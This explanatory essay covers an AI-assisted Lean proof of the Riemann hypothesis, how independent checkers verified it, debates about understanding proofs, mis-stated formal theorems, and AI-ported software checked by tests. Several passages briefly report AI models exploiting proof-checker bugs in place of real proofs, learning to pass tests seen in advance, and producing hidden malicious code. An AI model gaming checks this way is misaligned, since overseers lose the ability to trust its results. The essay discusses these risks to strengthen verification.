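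On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof also covers the *generalized* Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that Alpöge posted 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, along with a four-page note that didn't contain the argument. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. Reading the Lean files at ten seconds per line for 2,000 hours a year would take about 24 years.

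The people who checked the proof used computers instead. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, had compiled every file without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. As Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records, an independently written checker then accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds:

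1. The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The files compile. Dozens of people had compiled them and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem that Alpöge proved is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

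The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the files could not have affected them.

The fourth point needed more care than it would have a few years earlier. Every Lean proof has to pass a small program called the *kernel*. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had seen this happen only when someone asked for it. Breitner had just written con-leche, one of two checkers used on the Riemann proof that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. That guarantee depends on standard set theory, and its own proof also needs a checker, so some trust in software is still required. But a false proof would have had to get past every checker.

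On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels had accepted it by the next day. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in about five weeks. A "readable" edition is about four times as long. According to Fukui, the project's page carried the remark "No mathematician has read it through."

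The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Under its *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the Institute will not consider a solution until it has been published in a suitable outlet, two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The Institute responded to Alpöge's announcement on 4 December with its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which calls it "a moment of enormous historic significance". The update acknowledges that the rules date from a time when formal verification was much less developed, but maintains that their principles still apply and concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

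Even if a full paper had appeared that day, the Institute could not have considered it before December 2028. That delay suits a prize meant to deepen human understanding of mathematics, but there is little reason to wait that long before believing the theorem, and nothing in the statement implies that anyone should.

### What people have learned from the proof

Mathematicians already know the outline. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three steps:

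1. *An estimate from arithmetic.* It gives an upper limit for certain weighted totals over the primes. The limit holds throughout stretches of numbers that start as far out as one likes.
2. *A conversion by calculus.* If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line a = ½, these totals would have to break the limit. So there is no such zero.
3. *A reflection.* Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros form mirror images across the line. If there are none on the right, there are none on the left either.

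The guide treats the second and third steps as well understood. The third explains why ruling out zeros on one side is enough. The first step is the hard one and involves chains of about √x *theta lifts*, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Fukui notes that Alpöge credits Claude with choosing the length of the chains.

Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini, to try to turn the Lean proof into a readable paper, and posted a 164-page draft on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. The draft covers only the original zeta function. It first shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality and two estimates, which it derives from published theorems. It then breaks the main inequality into thirteen numbered claims in ordinary number-theoretic language and identifies the facts it takes from Lean. It also works through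 the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses.

None of the thirteen claims has a complete proof in the draft, but a specialist can now work on one of them without reading the Lean files from the beginning. This is unusually safe because people know from the formal proof that the final theorem is true. They can still waste effort if the AI systems have described an intermediate step wrongly.

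On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that builds on the Lean proof, its shorter version and Rubinstein's draft. It too leaves a central arithmetic bound unproved. By early December, people could explain how the Riemann hypothesis follows from this hard bound, but could not fully explain in ordinary mathematics why the bound is true.

Mathematicians are interested in understanding the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a lecture on it in Cambridge on 1 December. Fukui reports that three mathematicians have proposed an open collaboration to write a version that people can read. If mathematicians adapted the method to another problem themselves, that would be a better sign that they understood it than any paper.

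Other AI proofs have been easier to absorb. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker result, which human experts had already worked through. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how "digested" they were. The most digested concerned the equations for fluids without friction. Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu used AI heavily, but they also wrote a proof for human readers and formalized it in Lean. People announcing a result can therefore provide both an explanation and a machine-checkable proof if they take the time.

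A human-written proof of the generalized hypothesis came out on the same day as Alpöge's. In *Hurried Announcement*, Ravi Vakil (2026) posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo that used no AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had studied it for months, and Vakil said it was "so far looking good" and asked others to check and formalize it. The Lean result doesn't settle whether Masullo's argument works, because an argument with a true conclusion can still contain a mistake. If the argument works, people may learn more from it than they have from the Lean files.

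### Whether people need to understand a proof

Since 1976, when Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, mathematicians have argued about proofs that nobody can fully check by hand. Doubts about their program faded after Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof in 2005 that a small, general-purpose kernel could check. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. Fukui says that referees spent years on its 250 pages and three gigabytes of computation and were reportedly only "99% certain" at the end. Hales launched a project to formalize the whole proof, which finished in 2014. In both cases, people had devised the strategy and written it down before a computer certified the details, whereas with the Riemann hypothesis the certificate came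 first.

*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes what readers lose when this happens. Experienced mathematicians get an early impression of a proof from what the paper calls its "smell". A good smell comes partly from a story that shows which steps matter most, which are new and which are routine. A correct proof with no smell is "odorless", and the 17 million lines fit that description well.

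Klowden and Tao give two reasons to value the story. It helps readers see how an argument might extend to other problems, and it makes the argument more robust, because readers who know the strategy can often repair a local mistake. The first reason applies to every proof, whether or not it has been checked. The second matters much less once a kernel has accepted the proof, since there are no mistakes left to repair, but it still matters for AI proofs without a formal version. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and three that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

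In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued in a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that solving them is only a proxy for understanding. The proxy used to work because a person could hardly solve such a problem without developing ideas that others could use. If an AI system can solve one and leave the ideas buried in code, the solution is no longer good evidence that anyone understands more.

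Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, found "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's papers but called the papers "atrociously written". Mathematicians disagree about who should extract the ideas. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain it, including which steps are new. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving people who write a "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit that has gone to people who prove open problems.

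The record since the declaration supports both sides. People began explaining the Riemann proof within a day, so an unexplained proof doesn't necessarily discourage people from trying to understand it. But few problems are as famous, and attention is divided among hundreds of lesser results. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) had to appeal for volunteers to improve OpenAI's papers. The case for new forms of credit is strongest for results like these, which fewer people will explain out of curiosity.

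In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that part of a proof's purpose is to be understood. They say proofs have a special status because a reader can, in principle, check one without taking anyone's word for it, which requires the proof to contain ideas that people can grasp and share.

Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the Riemann proof without taking Alpöge's word for it, but they still rely on software they probably haven't inspected. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician who believes results verified in Lean, admits in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that this is "basically an appeal to authority".

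Ordinary proofs also involve much trust. Fukui cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. No referee has read all of it. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician, found errors in his own work years after publishing it. They had gone unnoticed because nobody checks every technical step by a trusted author. If only an intelligible proof could justify belief, mathematicians would have better reason to believe a long paper that a few people had skimmed than a theorem that several independent checkers had accepted, even though the theorem is more likely to be correct. De Toffoli and Duede are more convincing about what people want from a proof besides certainty.

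Fukui defends the opposing view that people who want to know whether a theorem is true need to understand only its statement, definitions and assumptions. He agrees, however, that people must understand the proof before they can use its ideas elsewhere. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) also puts reliability first, and values mathematics above all for its support for science and civilization.

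Programmers can use the generalized Riemann hypothesis to test whether large numbers are prime without understanding its proof. Mathematicians have long known that, if the hypothesis is true, a number n is prime if it passes a quick test for every starting value up to 2(ln n)², where ln is the natural logarithm. For a hundred-digit number, that is about 106,000 starting values, which a computer can check easily. Before November 2026, passing the test proved that n was prime only on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. The test no longer depends on that assumption, and a programmer can rely on it without knowing about theta lifts. A mathematician who wants to prove something new about primes gains much less from the statement of the hypothesis alone.

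The two views therefore mostly concern different tasks. An overseer needs a reliable check of the right statement to accept a result, but someone has to understand the argument to extend the result or notice where it stops applying.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Accepting a proof on these terms is safe only if someone has read the statement correctly, and even a short statement can mislead. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog Xena, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write it in Lean as:

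for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right and Lean compiles it, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is false, so nobody could prove it.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because it leaves an AI system with nothing it can prove. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone corrects the error by requiring a, b and c to be positive, but also requires c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is always larger than cⁿ, and a proof of a few lines would pass the machine check. An overseer who didn't read the conditions might think the proof had settled a problem that took more than 350 years to solve.

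Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report on the project that produced Mathlib's formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and Fukui describes how experts examined it. The statement once had a harmless weakness. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, where the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, but Lean requires one, and the definition supplied a value that nobody had chosen. If that value had been 0, it would have counted as a zero off the critical line and made the formal hypothesis false. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1. This work predates Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have shaped the statement to suit it.

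Sutherland reduced the remaining risk by linking the result to statements that don't mention zeros, using separate formal proofs that they are equivalent to the hypothesis. One of these, due to Jeffrey Lagarias, uses σ(n), the sum of all the numbers that divide n, and H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. It says that for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) × ln(H(n))

where exp(x) is e to the power x. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32. Someone who has never studied complex numbers can understand this version and try it on other values of n.

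Buzzard describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of code from an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all 5,600 carefully. Reading only those lines cuts a reader's work by about 98%, and Lean Atlas is a tool for reducing what people must review. But an expert still needs a long time to read 5,600 lines of advanced mathematics.

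Buzzard thinks the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof does rule out some mistakes in the definitions, but not all. The theorem says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, that group would be a counterexample and there would be no proof. But the theorem would still be true if the list contained extra groups that don't belong there, or if the definition of "simple" were too narrow.

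OpenAI's October release shows that a paper's Lean code can prove much less than the paper claims. Buzzard estimates that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but readers who see that a paper comes with Lean code may assume it does.

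A missing step can also be hidden in a theorem's statement, as an extra condition. Lean can list every unproved assumption behind a theorem, so "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a proof nobody has written yet, is easy to catch. The list doesn't include conditions written into the theorem itself.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, describes such a case from personal experience. Fukui had written a long paper arguing that nine different square numbers cannot form a three-by-three magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal has the same total. A reviewer declined to look for the error and suggested formalizing the argument in Lean with the help of AI.

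Most of the proof went through, but one step wrongly assumed that an expression that isn't a square as a formula can never equal a square number. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but it equals 1, a square number, when t = 0. Lean could confirm only that the theorem follows if the missing claim is true. The formal result compiles and depends on no unusual axioms, so an overseer who checked only those two things might think Fukui had solved the problem. Fukui had to write the missing claim down as a condition, and so discovered a gap that had gone unnoticed in sixty pages.

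### A checked claim and an unchecked explanation

Even when the formal statement is right, Lean may not have checked the explanation that people read. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean version and found that they don't correspond.

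People often confuse two tasks. In the first, an AI system receives a formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any Lean proof of the statement. In the second, it has to translate the written proof faithfully, step by step. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is correct, because the system may have proved the statement in a different way.

A certificate can be correct even when the explanation that comes with it is wrong. Suppose an AI system explains that 1 + 2 + … + n equals n(n + 1)/2 because each of the n columns in the pairing proof adds up to n. This is wrong because each column adds up to n + 1. The system then supplies a correct Lean proof by induction. The certificate shows that the formula is true, but a student who learns the written argument will get other sums wrong.

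A mismatch like the one in the Navier–Stokes proof means that readers can't rely on Lean to have found any mistakes in the written proof. It doesn't refute the theorem that Lean checked, provided the formal statement is right. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. This result concerns the hardest possible cases, and an expert can still compare a particular text with its formal translation, which is how the team found the mismatch.

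*Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) audits the Lean files for the Riemann proof in response to a manuscript in which J. L. Nielsen called the proof invalid because some of its definitions are trivially true. Suppose that a file defines a "good lattice" so loosely that every lattice counts as good, then proves that a certain lattice is good. This result is of no interest, but the definition can't make a false conclusion provable. If a later step needs a property that good lattices were supposed to have, someone has to prove that property separately, or the kernel will reject the step.

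An empty definition therefore can't undermine the final theorem unless it is part of the theorem's statement, and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Mathlib's definitions. An empty definition could still mislead people trying to learn from the proof. They would assume that "good lattice" means something, and might build their explanation on a step that contributes nothing to the proof.

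### Software accepted on tests

Programmers now accept large amounts of AI work that nobody has read closely, and most of it has no formal proof. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes porting Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised Claude, which ported the roughly 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, or about 49,000 lines a day. Reading one day's lines at ten seconds each would take 135 hours, so one person could not have reviewed all the code during the port. Most of the evidence that the new version worked had to come from automatic checks.

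Porting a program suits automatic checks because the old program already shows what the new one should do. A developer can give both the same input and compare the outputs. If they differ, one of the programs is wrong, and nobody has to understand the code to see it. Tests written for the old program are also useful because they existed before the AI system wrote the new one.

Tests cover only the cases that someone has tried. If a program passes 10,000 tests chosen at random from real use, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 3 cases in 10,000. If people run it a million times a day, it could still fail about 300 times a day. Real tests are rarely a random sample, because programmers write them for the situations they think of. Comparing two versions of a program also misses any fault that both share, and it may not reveal a security flaw that appears only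 when an attacker supplies unusual input.

The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that could use a piece of memory after the program has released it, a common cause of crashes and security holes. This check resembles a certificate because it covers every input and doesn't depend on who wrote the code. But it covers only certain kinds of error, and programmers can mark sections of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler can't check. A reviewer with little time could sensibly start with those sections.

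Human review may add less protection than people expect. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, students accepted nearly half of the wrong programs that a model wrote after training, even though the programs were short and the students could run them. Professional engineers who know a project well might do much better, but they have to review far more code. Tests are weaker evidence if the AI system has seen them in advance, because it may learn to pass them without writing correct code. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden until the work is finished.

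Checking AI-written code can be dangerous because compiling or testing it may run it. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the files in an isolated part of his computer in case they contained code that could delete his data. His computer then ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

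For some small and important programs, a proof can provide assurance that tests cannot. In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification could never do for programs what proofs do for mathematics, because people come to trust a theorem by discussing, simplifying and using it. Mathematicians relied on Breitner's con-leche, a program with a formal proof, within weeks of its creation. Its most important property, that it never accepts a false proof, can be stated in one sentence. Nobody could describe everything that Bun should do so briefly, because its users expect it to run an enormous variety of programs, many of which depend on undocumented details. A developer who wanted to prove the new version correct would first have to work out what it should do.
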